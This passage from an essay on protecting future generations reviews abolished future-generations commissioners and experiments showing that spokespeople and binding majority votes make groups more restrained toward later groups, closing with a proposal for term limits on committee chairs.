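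Stronger offices have not lasted. Israel's commissioner for future generations served from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary's from 2008 to 2012, after which Hungary made the post a deputy within its human rights office. John and MacAskill infer that offices with a veto or similar powers are too partisan to survive a change of government. But two cases are limited evidence, and weaker offices can be abolished too. Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which could only give advice.

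A Japanese experiment gives more direct evidence that a spokesperson can change a group's decision. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) put 180 students into groups of three and arranged the groups in chains, with each group representing a generation. The first group in each chain chose either 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen to split among its members. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. Each later group faced the same kind of choice.

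In some chains, one member of each group had instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although that member's pay came from the present group's share. Of the 35 groups with such a spokesperson, 21 (60%) chose the smaller sum, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28%) without one. The spokespeople also seem to have persuaded others, since 54% of their fellow group members ended up favouring the smaller sum, compared with 28% of people in groups without a spokesperson.

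Kamijo and colleagues used a questionnaire to identify participants who generally cared about other people's outcomes. In groups made up entirely of such people, the spokesperson made no clear difference. Of the other groups, 13 of the 21 with a spokesperson chose the smaller sum, compared with none of the 9 without one.

The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 groups were not independent, and there were only 12 chains. Results also overlapped between chains with and without a spokesperson. The most generous chain without one chose the smaller sum three times out of five, while three of the chains with one did so only twice. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have wanted to do what their professors seemed to expect, and that participants could see members of later groups in the waiting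 room. The spokesperson also made up a third of any group that had one, which in the US Senate would mean 33 senators.

### A vote that binds everyone

Changing how a group decides can protect later groups even if no one speaks for them. *Cooperating with the future*, by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, reports an experiment in which groups of five drew on a shared pool of 100 units worth money. Each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise, every later group got nothing. There was an 80% chance that another group would follow.

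When people chose individually how much to take, most took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet of the 18 pools that had a second group waiting, only 4 refilled, and by the fourth group none were left. In another 20 pools, the five members of each group voted on how much each person should take, and everyone received the median (middle) vote. All 20 of these pools lasted until the game ended.

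A simple calculation explains much of the difference. Suppose fair players always take 10 units and greedy players take 20. When people choose individually, all five must be fair for the pool to survive. Hauser and colleagues observed 68% fair players without voting, which makes the chance of that about 15%. Under voting, three fair players are enough, so the same share gives an 81% chance. Voting also raised the share of fair players to 88%, perhaps because people no longer feared that others would take advantage of their restraint. With that share, the chance of a fair majority is 99%.

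Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, ran a similar game in which the pool refilled only if a group took 40 units or fewer. Groups left enough for it to refill 17% of the time without voting and 88% of the time with it. Voting worked almost as well when players knew only that the threshold was between 30 and 50 units, which is more like the uncertainty about how much warming the climate can bear. But players could earn a bonus of at most one dollar, so restraint cost them little.

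The vote has to bind everyone. When Hauser and colleagues let two of the five players ignore it, many more pools failed. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84% of pools survived fifteen groups when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% when two could ignore it. The benefit may also shrink when voters elect representatives to decide for them. Balmford and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which cooperation fell under that arrangement.

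In a legislature, majority voting can similarly keep a few selfish members from doing much harm, whatever their age, as long as most members care about the future. That protection fails where one person can act alone. A committee chair who can stop a climate or pensions bill from reaching a vote has the same power as the one greedy player who empties the pool. Term limits for committee chairs would shorten the time anyone holds that power.
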